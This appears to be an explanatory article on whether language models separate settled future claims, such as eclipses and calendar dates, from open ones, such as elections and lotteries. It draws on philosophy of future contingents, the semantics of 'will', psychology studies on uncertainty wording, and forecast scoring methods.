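# Do language models separate settled claims about the future from open ones?

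## What makes a claim about the future settled or open

A claim about the future is settled when present facts, rules or laws of nature already determine whether it is true, even if the speaker doesn't know the answer. For example, 1 January 2030 will be a Tuesday, and nothing that happens before then should change that. A claim is open when present facts leave the matter undecided. Any claim about who will win the US presidential election in November 2028 is open because the result depends on things that nobody has done yet. Philosophers call open claims future contingents. The event that such a claim predicts must be neither impossible nor inevitable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*.

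People ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, both settled and open questions about the future. A model can answer with "will", "might", a percentage or a refusal. Testing whether that choice depends on how settled the claim is requires a clear idea of what separates settled claims from open ones, and the difference seems to be one of degree.

### From the calendar to the lottery

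We can work out by arithmetic alone that 1 January 2030 will be a Tuesday. 1 January 2027 is a Friday. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so it moves New Year's Day forward by one weekday, and a leap year moves it by two. 2027 and 2029 are ordinary years and 2028 is a leap year, so the date moves four weekdays, from Friday to Tuesday. This could be wrong only if we miscounted or if governments dropped the calendar.

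Predicting an eclipse takes physics as well. NASA's *Eclipses During 2027* lists a total solar eclipse for 2 August 2027, greatest at 10:07 Universal Time, with 6 minutes 23 seconds of totality and a shadow track 258 kilometres wide. The European Space Agency's *Total solar eclipse 2 August 2027 Global map* (2026) shows the track crossing southern Spain, northern Africa and the Arabian Peninsula. These figures carry a small error. Espenak warned in *Path of the Total Solar Eclipse of 2026 Aug 12* that his calculations for that eclipse left out the mountains and valleys on the Moon's edge, which can move the limits of the track by 1 to 3 kilometres and change the duration by 1 to 3 seconds. Errors of that size matter to someone standing at the edge of the track, but they don't affect whether there will be an eclipse.

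One event can support both a settled claim and an open one. It is settled that the Moon will cover the Sun during the total solar eclipse of 2027, but open whether people on the ground will have a clear view. The astronomy site Space.com notes in *Total solar eclipse 2027* that the chance of cloud rises southeast of Luxor, towards Saudi Arabia, Yemen and the Indian Ocean. It is easy to write a careless sentence that doesn't separate the two claims.

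Next comes the scheduled event. US law puts presidential elections on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November, which in 2028 is the 7th. That is a present fact about a rule. "An election will take place on 7 November 2028" is a prediction that people will carry the rule out, and plans do slip: the 2020 Olympics had a date for years, and Tokyo held them in 2021. The prediction about the election is still a very safe one. The United States voted on time in 1864, in the middle of a civil war, and moving the date would take an act of Congress. But the safety comes from that record and that obstacle. The schedule alone fixes only the plan. (English lets a speaker blur this by saying "the election is on 7 November", in the present tense.)

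Some forecasts rest on a strong trend rather than a rule. More people will almost certainly be alive on 1 January 2030 than today, because births outnumber deaths by tens of millions a year and only a huge catastrophe would reverse that within three years. This forecast may deserve as much confidence as the election date, but it depends on the trend continuing.

Who will win the 2028 presidential election is an open question. Nobody has chosen the candidates, and the campaign, the economy and the voters' moods of late 2028 don't exist yet. But some claims about the winner are settled, or close to it, such as that the winner will be at least 35 years old, which the Constitution requires.

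Claims about pure chance are at the far end of the range, where the outcome is most open. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible combinations, and if the machine is fair, no study of past draws favours any of them. Yet someone with a single ticket can be more than 99.9999% sure of not winning the jackpot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* gives the example of the claim that exactly 3,245 pigeons will walk in Piazza San Marco tomorrow. Nothing today rules it out, but it is very unlikely. An open claim can therefore be far from fifty-fifty and even deserve near-total confidence, so a model that sounds sure a lottery ticket won't win the jackpot has made no mistake.

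### Fixed but unknown

An outcome can also be settled but still uncertain to the person guessing it. Suppose someone rolls a die under a cup and leaves the cup in place. A player who guesses the number has a one in six chance of being right, the same as before the roll. But the roll has settled the number, which was open until then, and lifting the cup would reveal it.

An open claim can become settled. The debate over future contingents concerns historical necessity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that what is not necessary at one moment may become necessary later. The outcome of the 2028 election is open today, but it will be settled once the polls have closed and the votes are fixed, even before anyone has counted them.

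People seem to feel this difference even when the odds are the same. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) reviews several experiments on it. In one, Robinson and colleagues showed children aged four to six a bag of orange and green blocks. The children could put trays under an orange door and a green door to get ready for whichever colour came out. Before a block was picked, most children put trays under both doors. Once the experimenter had picked a block but kept it hidden, most put a tray under only one, apparently their best guess. In a study by Brun and Teigen, adults preferred to guess the roll of a die, the sex of a child or the result of a football match before the event rather than after it.

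Language models have their own version of the covered die. A language model learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict which piece of text comes next, and the date where that text stops is the model's training cutoff. Anthropic's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model the company released on 1 September 2026. Between those dates, on 12 August, a total solar eclipse crossed northern Spain. Text from before June is enough to answer when the eclipse would reach Burgos, because astronomers had worked that out long before. Whether cloud covered Burgos at that moment is also a fixed fact, and thousands of people know it, but no text from June contains it.

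The training data contains neither the answer about Burgos nor the answer to whether cloud will cover Luxor during the eclipse of August 2027. A web search would find the answer about Burgos, but the one about Luxor won't be available until the eclipse happens.

The cutoff is also less exact than a single date suggests. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the data for an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ends in July 2025, while the company's comparison table lists the model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" as February 2025. This is probably because people keep writing about any given month for years afterwards, so the training data contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff.

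### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers on risk and judgment call the uncertainty about the covered die epistemic. It comes from missing knowledge, and the right information would remove it. They call the uncertainty about the die still in the hand aleatory (some papers write "aleatoric"). It comes from chance in the world, and no information available now would remove it.

Most real events involve both kinds of uncertainty. Fox and Ülkümen open with the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Barack Obama called bin Laden's presence there a "55/45 situation". That uncertainty was epistemic, because bin Laden either was there or wasn't, and a better informant could have settled it. Whether the mission would succeed if he was there depended on the machinery, soldiers and defenders that night, which no informant could have settled. Similarly, in an election, more polling would establish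 what voters think today, but not what will happen to their opinions over the next two years.

The two kinds of uncertainty can be nested. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind pressing on a building. Gusts are random, but engineers estimate their probabilities from a limited number of past measurements, so those estimates are also uncertain, and more data would improve them.

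There is a formula that tries to pull the two apart. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper about uncertainty in language models, discuss a version from Depeweg and colleagues:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty left once the true hypothesis is known + information gained by learning which hypothesis is true

The first term on the right is meant to be the aleatory part and the second the epistemic part. For a fair coin before the toss, the total is one bit, the uncertainty of an even two-way choice. All of it falls in the first term, because knowing that the coin is fair doesn't make the toss any less uncertain. For a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, with no clue as to which, the total is again one bit, but all of it falls in the second term, because learning which coin it is would remove all the uncertainty. Anyone asked for the probability of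 heads should say 50% in both cases, so a stated probability isn't enough to tell which kind of uncertainty lies behind it.

Experts disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that a rival school measures it by how many hypotheses remain possible. The trick coin leaves only two, so that school counts its epistemic uncertainty as close to zero. When Mucsányi and colleagues applied a wide range of uncertainty measures to neural networks, the aleatory and epistemic estimates were strongly correlated, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The distinction works well enough for sorting questions into groups by hand, but measurements of it taken from inside a model deserve much less trust.

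### The sea battle

In chapter 9 of *On Interpretation*, Aristotle considers the sentence "There will be a sea battle tomorrow". If it is true today, he reasons, then nobody can prevent the battle, and if it is false today, the battle is already impossible. But admirals can still order a battle or call it off. On the usual reading, he concludes that the sentence is not yet true or false, although it is true that there either will or won't be a battle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with "There was a sea battle yesterday". Like a claim about the covered die, that sentence is already true or false even if the speaker has heard no news.

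Later philosophers have disagreed about the logic, and some hold that the sentence about tomorrow is already true or false, though nobody can find out which. Determinism raises a more difficult objection. It is the view that the state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails its state at every later time. If that is right, today's facts already fix the winner in 2028 and the next lottery numbers, so no claims about the future seem to be open.

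We can use the distinction without deciding whether determinism is true, though. For a speaker or a model, a claim is settled or open relative to the information anyone could get now by looking, asking or calculating. Anyone can calculate the eclipse or lift the cup. Present facts might entail the result of an election two years away, but no one can collect those facts, so the result is open relative to available information even in a deterministic universe. In a 2008 paper listed on PhilPapers, Barnes and Cameron argue that under deterministic laws a future can also be open in itself, not just relative to available information.

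If the line between settled and open claims depends on the information available, it can move. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance for most purposes. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, and the uncertainty would then be epistemic. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) offers a working definition for engineers, in which an uncertainty is epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if they don't. That leaves little room for argument about eclipses and lotteries but quite a lot about next week's weather, so a fair test of a language model should probably rely mainly on the clear cases.

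### What a model could do with the difference

A model's tone comes mainly from the text it learned from, in which people write about eclipses and elections differently, and from fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a model after the main run. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the ways to adapt a general model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers. In reinforcement learning, it gets a reward for answers that human raters or an automatic check score highly. Either method could strengthen the habits in the original text or weaken them, for instance if raters prefer confident answers about everything.

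Three broad patterns could result, and each could appear in the words a model uses, in the probabilities it gives, or in its decision to answer at all. Here they are for the 2027 eclipse and for a candidate, A, in the 2028 election:

| | Equal certainty | Equal hedging | Tracking the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The eclipse will happen; A will win | The eclipse may happen; A may win | The eclipse will happen; A may win |
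| Stated probability | 99% for both | 60% for both | Over 99% for the eclipse; 55% for A |
| Decision to answer | Answers both outright | Declines both | Answers on the eclipse; declines to name a winner |

The three rows may not agree for a given model. A model might write "may" about every claim but, when asked for probabilities, give 99% for a settled claim and 55% for an open one. It might also distinguish settled claims from open ones but forecast badly, for example by giving 55% to a candidate who never had much chance. Researchers therefore score probabilities against results as well as against each other.

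The cloud over Burgos, which the table leaves out, may be the hardest case to handle well. The useful answer is that the fact exists but is later than the model's training data, and that a weather record would have it. "Nobody can know that yet" would be false, and a guess at the odds would be a poor substitute for looking it up. For the cloud over Luxor next August, the useful answer is a probability based on past Augusts. Replying "I don't know" to both questions would be truthful, but it wouldn't tell the person asking which answer was worth looking up.

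## How English and its speakers mark the difference

English verbs have a past ending, "-ed", but no future one. To put an event in the future, speakers usually add "will" or "going to", or just use the present tense. Cariani's *Future Displacement and Modality* cites a survey of 222 languages, about half of which work like English. People use "will" for both eclipses and football results, so finding the word in a model's answer doesn't show whether the model is presenting the event as settled. Linguists still disagree about what "will" contributes to a sentence's meaning.

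### What "will" commits a speaker to

One account treats "will" as the mirror image of the past tense. "Jodie Foster won an Oscar" is true if she wins one at some time before now, and "Jodie Foster will win an Oscar" is true if she wins one at some time after now. The logician Arthur Prior built a logic of time on this idea. On this account, "will" only places an event after now, and other words have to express how certain it is.

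Many linguists now class "will" as a modal instead, a word like "must" or "may" that introduces possibilities beyond what is actually the case. *A unified analysis of the future as epistemic modality* (Giannakidou and Mari, 2017) starts with sentences that are not about the future. For example, someone who hears the doorbell says "That will be the postman." The speaker is inferring who is already at the door, just as with "That must be the postman."

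Greek and Italian speakers often use the future form for conclusions about the present or past. The Italian sentence "Giovanni sarà stato malato ieri" uses the future form of "to be" to say that Giovanni must have been ill yesterday. "It must be raining" is odd from someone watching the rain fall but fine from someone who has only seen a wet umbrella, and the same is true of the Italian future. Giannakidou and Mari argue that since the future form needs this meaning anyway, the simplest assumption is that it has the same meaning in predictions. "Gianni will arrive tomorrow" would then express a conclusion from what the speaker knows and signal that the speaker doesn't know the arrival as a fact.

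Cariani, in *The Modal Future Hypothesis Debugged*, agrees that "will" is a modal but denies that it works like "must". A "must" sentence is about a whole range of possibilities, whereas a forecast seems to be about only one, the future that actually happens. Cariani's example is a fair coin whose result nothing yet determines. Someone who knows this should be about 50% confident that the coin will land heads. But if "will" meant "in every way things could go from here", that person would know the sentence is false and should give it no credence. Likewise, if the coin favours heads 80% of the time, it is fine to say "It is likely that the coin will land heads", and the "every way" reading can't explain why.

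Judging a forecast afterwards raises the same problem. Suppose Nara says on Monday that it will rain tomorrow, and on Tuesday it rains. Nara was right, and nobody would object that on Monday it could still have stayed dry. Negation raises the problem too. "No one will pass" amounts to "Everyone will fail", but "No one has to pass" is very different from "Everyone has to fail".

Cariani and Paolo Santorio therefore proposed that "will" selects a single future. Let w be the world in which we are judging the sentence, and let D be the set of possible worlds that match the settled facts up to the moment of speaking. A function σ picks one world out of D, and if w is itself in D, it has to pick w. Then:

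"It will rain" is true in w exactly when it rains in σ(w, D)

For a plain forecast, this means only that "It will rain" is true if it does rain. Selection matters in conditionals. "If the coin lands on its edge, we will toss it again" restricts D to worlds where the coin lands on its edge. The actual world probably isn't one of them, so σ has to select a different world.

Neither account explains every example. Cariani argues against a simple version of the "must" view, in which the possibilities are the ways the world could go. Giannakidou and Mari base the possibilities on what the speaker knows instead. The coin example still looks like a problem for them, because knowing that a coin is fair supports heads no better than tails, yet people don't treat "The coin will land heads" as simply false. The postman example is a problem for Cariani, who mentions such uses in a note but doesn't explain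 them.

This dispute matters less for judging a model than it might seem, because on all of these accounts "will" fits open claims as well as settled ones. But a bare "will" does commit the speaker to the claim. "It will rain but it might not" sounds like a contradiction, and Cariani revised the theory partly because the original version couldn't explain why. "A will win the 2028 election" is grammatical, but a model that writes it has ruled out the other candidates without any grounds.

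### Whether a forecast is true yet

The sea battle raises the separate issue of whether "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true when somebody says it. Two well-known theories represent time as a tree, with a single trunk for the past and many branches for the possible futures.

Richmond Thomason proposed in 1970 that a sentence is true now if it is true on every branch, false now if it is false on every branch, and otherwise neither. This method is called supervaluation. While the admirals are undecided, the sentence about the battle is neither true nor false, but "Either there will be a battle or there won't" is true now because it is true on every branch. Aristotle seems to have wanted this combination.

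On John MacFarlane's relativism, a claim's truth also depends on when someone judges it. The sentence spoken today is neither true nor false if judged today, but true if judged tomorrow evening, after the sea battle. This fits Nara's forecast better than Thomason's theory, on which the forecast wasn't true on Monday and Tuesday's rain doesn't change that. People don't talk that way about forecasts that turn out right.

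Cariani warns against confusing either theory with an account of the word "will". Someone can think that time branches and that "will" is a plain tense, or that time doesn't branch and that "will" is a modal.

A claim is settled if it has the same truth value on every branch of the tree, and open if its truth value varies between branches. The eclipse of August 2027 happens on every branch, and the covered die shows the same number on all of them. Neither theory requires speakers to avoid open claims, since they can reasonably assign a probability of 55% to a sentence that isn't true yet.

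### Why trains leave tomorrow but teams don't win

"The train leaves at six tomorrow" is normal English. "The home side wins tomorrow" is odd, even from a fan who has no doubts. Linguists call the first sentence a futurate, meaning that it describes a planned or fixed future event in the present tense, without "will". Cariani contrasts the acceptable "Federer plays Nadal tonight" with the unacceptable "That string breaks within the first hour of play", said of a frayed racket string. In Italian the present tense is fine for the string too, so the restriction is a rule of English that other languages need not share.

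Bridget Copley explains the difference through plans. A futurate needs somebody who has committed to the event and has the power to bring it about. A railway company can commit to a departure. The home side can plan to win, but it doesn't have the power to ensure a win, because the other team is trying to win too. If this explanation is right, "The home side wins tomorrow" should sound normal when somebody does control the result. It does sound normal when a gambler who has bribed the visiting team says it to a friend.

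In Stefan Kaufmann's account, the present facts must already settle the event. This easily explains why "The sun rises at 5:42 tomorrow" is good English although nobody planned the sunrise. Copley's account has to treat the laws of nature as the planner. The train example is harder for Kaufmann because trains break down. Strictly speaking, a timetable doesn't settle when a train will leave tomorrow, so the speaker must be setting breakdowns aside. Both accounts also allow "The election is on 7 November".

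Whether the futurate sounds natural depends on whether the event is settled, not on how probable it is. A lottery ticket is far more likely to miss the jackpot than any train is to leave on time, yet "This ticket loses on Saturday" sounds odd, while "The draw is on Saturday" is fine.

This makes the futurate the clearest mark of settledness in English grammar, but a test can count only its misuse as an error, not its absence. A model that writes "Brazil wins the next World Cup" as a forecast has presented an open claim as fixed, but "The eclipse will begin" is as correct as "The eclipse begins". A count of present-tense verbs would also have to exclude clauses with "if", "when" and "hope", since a speaker who says "If the home side wins tomorrow" isn't claiming that it will.

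### How sure, and on what evidence

Kasper Boye's book *Epistemic Meaning* (2012) compares how languages express certainty. It distinguishes the evidence for a claim from the speaker's commitment to it, though English speakers often conflate the two. English marks evidence with words such as "apparently" and "reportedly". Commitment ranges from full ("certainly") through partial ("probably") to neutral ("might or might not").

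Speakers can be equally sure of two claims on quite different evidence. Someone can be practically certain that there will be an eclipse, based on a calculation of that particular event, and practically certain that a lottery ticket will lose, based on the odds for all tickets of that kind. "Almost certainly" expresses how sure the speaker is, but not whether the matter is settled. A listener can learn that from "astronomers have calculated it" or "the odds are millions to one". A test that looks only at hedges and boosters will therefore miss some of the places where English speakers show the difference.

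### "90% sure" and "a 90% chance"

Psychologists have tested whether people choose different words for epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge) and aleatory uncertainty (chance) when the degree of commitment is the same. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (2016) reports six studies comparing confidence statements, such as "I am 90% sure", with likelihood statements, such as "I think there is a 90% chance". Ülkümen, Fox and Malle expected people to use confidence statements for epistemic uncertainty and likelihood statements for aleatory uncertainty.

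In the first study, they searched every *New York Times* article from 2008 and 2009 for statements with confidence words ("sure", "confident" or "certain") or likelihood words ("chance", "likely", "likelihood" or "probability"). They kept 965 statements in which a person expressed uncertainty about an actual event, of which 361 used confidence words and 604 used likelihood words. Of the statements about future events, 71% used likelihood words, compared with 45% for past events and 46% for present ones. Likelihood words appeared in 69% of statements about events the speaker couldn't control, but only 21% of statements about events the speaker had some influence over.

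The gap between future and past events disappeared when Ülkümen and colleagues analysed all the features together, which weakens the evidence that English speakers mark the future with "chance" and "likely". With the other features held constant, confidence words were only half a percentage point more common for past events than for future ones, and 4 points more common for present events. Neither difference was statistically reliable. Having some influence over the event still raised the use of confidence words by 43 points. The analysis may have removed part of what makes the future different, because one of the features held constant was the coders' own impression of whether the uncertainty came from missing knowledge or from randomness in the world. Still, when an event happens seems to matter less than whether anyone could know or control the outcome.

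In the second study, 154 students at the University of Southern California each saw ten events and chose whether "I am __% sure" or "I think there is an __% chance" sounded more natural. They also rated how knowable and how random each event was on seven-point scales. They chose "sure" about 3 percentage points more often for each extra point of knowability and about 2 percentage points less often for each extra point of randomness. These effects are small. If the trend held across the whole scale, going from completely unknowable to completely knowable would change fewer than one choice in five.

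The size of the probability had a more visible effect. Students who chose "sure" then filled in an average of 74.7%, and those who chose "chance" an average of 53.2%. A speaker who says "sure" may therefore be reacting to a high probability and not to the kind of uncertainty, so a fair comparison has to keep the probability fixed. Students also chose "sure" more often for events in their own lives, such as going to bed before one in the morning, than for events in the world, such as an earthquake in Los Angeles.

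The students rated "Intelligent life exists on other planets" 4.18 for randomness and only 3.88 for knowability, although it is already true or false. Whether they would take part in another experiment that semester was still open, yet they rated it 2.85 for randomness and 5.10 for knowability. They apparently judged whether they could find out or decide the answer, not whether the facts were already fixed. The rating scale also mixes these two ideas. In the version printed in *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an earlier draft of related research, one of the ten items is that the outcome "has been determined in advance", which is close to settledness. Others concern expert advice, skill and whether the outcome feels unpredictable.

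In a smaller study of 40 students, those who felt more in control of their lives chose "sure" more often for events about themselves (a correlation of 0.34). For events in the world, the correlation was 0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a group.

Listeners also notice the difference. Ülkümen and colleagues gave 128 students pairs of speakers who stated the same probability in different words. In one pair, the first speaker said "I am 90% sure that Chip wore a vest sometime last week" and the second gave a 90% chance. The students decided which speaker had seen Chip that week and which was thinking about how often Chip wears vests. For that pair, 92% of students matched the speakers as the researchers predicted. Agreement was lower for other pairs, such as 62% for two doctors giving the same diagnosis. The 105 students in the main analysis averaged 7.8 predicted matches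 out of ten, where guessing would give five.

The last two studies tested the reverse, whether the wording affects what people think about. In one, 374 people recruited online completed sentences such as "I am 60% sure that" and "I think there is a 60% chance that". They later rated the events in their "sure" sentences as more knowable and less random than those in their "chance" sentences, by 0.45 points on a combined scale. Two judges who couldn't see the original phrases found a larger gap of 0.80 points. But the phrase, the percentage and the order of presentation together explained less than 5% of the variation in the ratings.

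In the other study, 299 students at UCLA judged whether a friend called Tom had worn a cap to a lecture the day before. Their two clues were their own vague or clear impression of having seen the cap and how often Tom wore one. Students who filled in "I am __% sure" gave more weight to the impression, and students who filled in "there is a __% chance" gave more weight to Tom's habits. The average percentage was about the same for both phrases. Anyone who asks a model "How sure are you?" in one test and "What is the chance?" in another should probably check whether the wording alone affects the answer.

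All of these studies leave out people who express no uncertainty. Ülkümen and colleagues collected only statements containing a word such as "sure" or "likely", which excludes a journalist's plain statement that an election is on Tuesday. Teigen and Juanchich (2024) observe that researchers have rarely compared predictions containing the word "certain" with plain ones. Grammar is therefore a better guide than the experiments for the most settled claims.

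### "I am uncertain" and "it is uncertain"

Speakers can also present uncertainty as their own or as a property of the event. Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen ran five studies comparing phrases such as "I am 70% certain" with "It is 70% certain" and "There is a 70% probability". People took the "I" phrases as personal views that revealed more about the speaker, and the others as more objective and reliable.

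Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, objected that some of these comparisons changed two things at once, since "I am certain" and "There is a probability" differ in both the subject and the uncertainty word. They had 192 people rate eight sentences about an 80% prospect of rain tomorrow, which covered every combination of subject and uncertainty word. Changing "I am" or "I think" to "It is" or "There is" made a sentence seem about one point more objective on a four-point scale, whichever uncertainty word it used. Changing "sure" or "certain" to "chance" or "probability" made people more inclined to think that the speaker was reasoning from how often it rains after such signs, and less from today's signs in particular, but only by 0.13 points on a four-point scale. The choice between "I" and "it" therefore had a much larger effect, but it affected how objective the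 sentence seemed and not whether it seemed to be about chance.

The subject of the sentence can still affect how a listener responds. In *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted* (Løhre and Teigen, 2020), people accepted uncertainty about the outcome of a decision more readily from a decision maker who said "It is uncertain" than from one who said "I am uncertain". But they accepted "I am uncertain" as a reason to put off the decision and gather more information. That seems sensible, because waiting to gather information helps only if there is relevant information to find.

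### Bolder numbers for knowable events

People's numbers change with the type of uncertainty as well as their words. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, found that people give probabilities closer to 0% or 100% for events they see as knowable. They asked 205 people for probabilities on questions from twelve subjects, and then asked how knowable each answer was. These are half of the results:

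| Question | Knowability (1 to 7) | Average distance from 50% | Answers of exactly 0% or 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Atlantic larger than the Indian Ocean? | 6.35 | 36 points | 43% |
| Does Istanbul have more people than Shanghai? | 5.96 | 33 points | 15% |
| Will Detroit have more violent crime per person than Columbus this year? | 4.52 | 31 points | 13% |
| Will Portland be warmer than Pittsburgh next 1 June? | 3.21 | 21 points | 1% |
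| Will Obama beat Romney? | 2.95 | 16 points | 5% |
| Will Italy beat Germany at football? | 2.40 | 10 points | 2% |

Across all twelve subjects, the correlation between knowability and distance from 50% was 0.91. The three questions rated most knowable were about geography and population, where the answers were already fixed. At least in this set, people treated settled claims differently from open ones.

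Part of the reason could be that people simply know more about oceans than about next June's weather. To allow for this, Tannenbaum and colleagues asked how strong the case was for each side (how good each team was, say, or how warm each city) and compared it with the stated probabilities. They used this relation:

odds of A over B = (strength of A ÷ strength of B)^k

A larger k means that the same imbalance in evidence produces a more extreme probability. In another study, 199 people judged which of two American cities had been warmer, either on average over the previous year or on one arbitrary day of it. The estimates of k were 2.17 for the yearly average and 1.53 for the single day. If someone rates one city as twice as warm as the other, these values give odds of about 4.5 to 1 (82%) for the year and 2.9 to 1 (74%) for the day. People were right to be more careful about the single day,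 because a city that is warmer on average can still be colder on a particular day.

The effect also appears when everyone judges the same events. Among 150 college basketball fans, those who rated a game one point more knowable gave probabilities 3.7 percentage points further from 50%. In another experiment, 100 students guessed a series of Xs and Os. Half were told that the series had a pattern and half that it was random. Later, the students told of a pattern gave probabilities 2.9 percentage points more extreme for the next July's temperatures. But their knowability ratings for the temperature questions weren't reliably higher than the other group's, so it isn't clear that a change in perceived knowability was the cause.

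When people saw events as more knowable, they gave more extreme probabilities. These separated likely events from unlikely ones more sharply but also strayed further from the real frequencies, and total accuracy was no better. A model shouldn't copy this habit in full. Moving towards 0% or 100% makes sense after finding the answer, but not just because an answer exists. For example, the number on the covered die is knowable, but someone who hasn't seen it should still give any guess a probability of one in six.

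### What a competent speaker would say

Put together, the grammar and the experiments suggest how a careful English speaker would talk about claims from the calendar to the lottery:

| Claim | A good way to say it | A misleading way |
|---|---|---|
| The weekday of 1 January 2030 | It's a Tuesday | It will probably be a Tuesday |
| The eclipse of 2 August 2027 | It reaches its maximum at 10:07 Universal Time | There's a good chance of an eclipse |
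| The date of the 2028 US election | It's on 7 November | It might be on 7 November |
| World population in 2030 | It will almost certainly be higher than now | It's higher in 2030 |
| The winner of the 2028 election | A has perhaps a 55% chance | A wins in 2028 |
| One lottery ticket | It almost certainly won't win the jackpot | It loses on Saturday |

The first three claims allow the plain present, and hedging them would suggest doubt that the facts don't support. A speaker who had heard of a serious attempt to move the election would switch to "The election is due on 7 November".

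The other three need "will", a hedge or a number. The right strength varies a great deal among them, so competent English speakers don't hedge every open claim equally. People may speak almost as firmly about the ticket as about the eclipse, but they don't use the present tense to say the ticket will lose, and if asked why they are so sure, they talk about odds.

A test should give some rows more weight than others. Using "A wins in 2028" as a forecast is a mistake, and one sentence is enough to reveal it. "I'm 55% sure" and "there's a 55% chance" are both acceptable, and people in the experiments often chose each. A preference that weak shows up only over many answers with the probability held equal.

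The cloud over Burgos in August 2026, just after the model's training cutoff, needs different wording again. "I don't know whether it was cloudy" means that the weather has already happened and the speaker doesn't know what it was. "It's uncertain whether Burgos will have cloud" implies that the weather is still undecided, so someone who reads it in December 2026 could reasonably conclude that the eclipse hasn't happened yet.

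## How to measure whether a model marks the difference

A model's probabilities are easier to score than its words or its decisions about whether to answer, because statisticians have been scoring forecasters since the 1950s. But calibration, the most familiar measure, is the wrong one for this question. A forecaster is calibrated if claims it gives a 70% chance come true about 70% of the time, and it can achieve that without distinguishing settled claims from open ones.

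### Why calibration isn't enough

Suppose a test contains 100 events. Fifty are settled, such as eclipses, and all of them happen. Each of the other 50 is a coin landing heads, which happens 25 times. Since 75 of the 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 75% every time is perfectly calibrated, despite giving eclipses and coin flips the same probability.

The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

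Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. In 1973 Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability and resolution are calculated by grouping forecasts that have the same stated probability. Reliability is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Zero is the best score, so the name is misleading. Resolution is the average squared difference between how often each group's events happened and how often events happened overall. Larger groups count for more in both averages. Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals their overall frequency times one minus that frequency, here 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. This term is unrelated to the distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty.

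Here are four forecasters on the same 100 events:

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 100% for settled events, 50% for coin flips | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 100% for everything | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50% for settled events, 100% for coin flips | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.375 |

The first two forecasters are equally well calibrated and differ only in resolution. In the second forecaster's groups, events happen 100% and 50% of the time, each 25 points from the overall 75%, so the resolution is 0.25², or 0.0625. The last forecaster has the difference backwards but gets the same resolution, because resolution depends on whether the groups differ, not on which got the higher number. So resolution has to be read together with reliability.

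Backwards forecasts occur in practice. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) asked twelve models whether share prices would be higher in ten trading days, and scored the 257 forecasts they made after seeing a full panel of market indicators. The models' average probability was 49.1%, close to the 50.6% of cases in which prices were higher. But prices were higher only 35.3% of the time when the models gave a probability of 55–65%, and 66.7% of the time when they gave 35–45%. The Brier score was 0.281, worse than forecasting 50% every time.

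Aggarwal split that score with a newer method that requires higher stated probabilities to go with higher observed frequencies, so backwards forecasts count as miscalibration. This gave 0.0391 for miscalibration, 0.0081 for resolution and 0.2500 for uncertainty. Under Murphy's grouping, the two backwards bands alone would have added about 0.017 of resolution, overstating how well the models separated likely events from unlikely ones. Another common measure, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gaps between stated probability and observed frequency. For the same forecasts, it was 0.079 with five bins and 0.211 with ten, which makes it hard to interpret.

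A model could get a good resolution score without recognising settled claims, by separating favourites from outsiders among the open ones. And if we replace the coin flips with the claim that a particular lottery ticket won't win the jackpot, a sensible forecaster gives every claim a probability of nearly 100% and gets almost no resolution. Probabilities can show the difference only if the open claims are far from certain and the model can work out the settled ones. Some of the settled claims should also be false ("1 January 2030 will be a Monday"), or a model could do well by agreeing with every claim about the calendar.

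### Counting hedges and boosters

The simplest way to measure wording is to count the words that weaken or strengthen a claim. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, publish a full list, which they built for models' verdicts on personal dilemmas from Reddit. Their hedges are "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain" and any form of "seem" or "appear". Their boosters are "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely". The score is:

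net stance = (boosters − hedges) ÷ words × 100

Their program skips a marker if "not", "never" or a similar word is among the three words before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster. They also checked some doubtful candidates by hand. None of the 200 sampled uses of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" was a real hedge. Most were plain assertions, such as "Your reaction is reasonable", so they left those words out.

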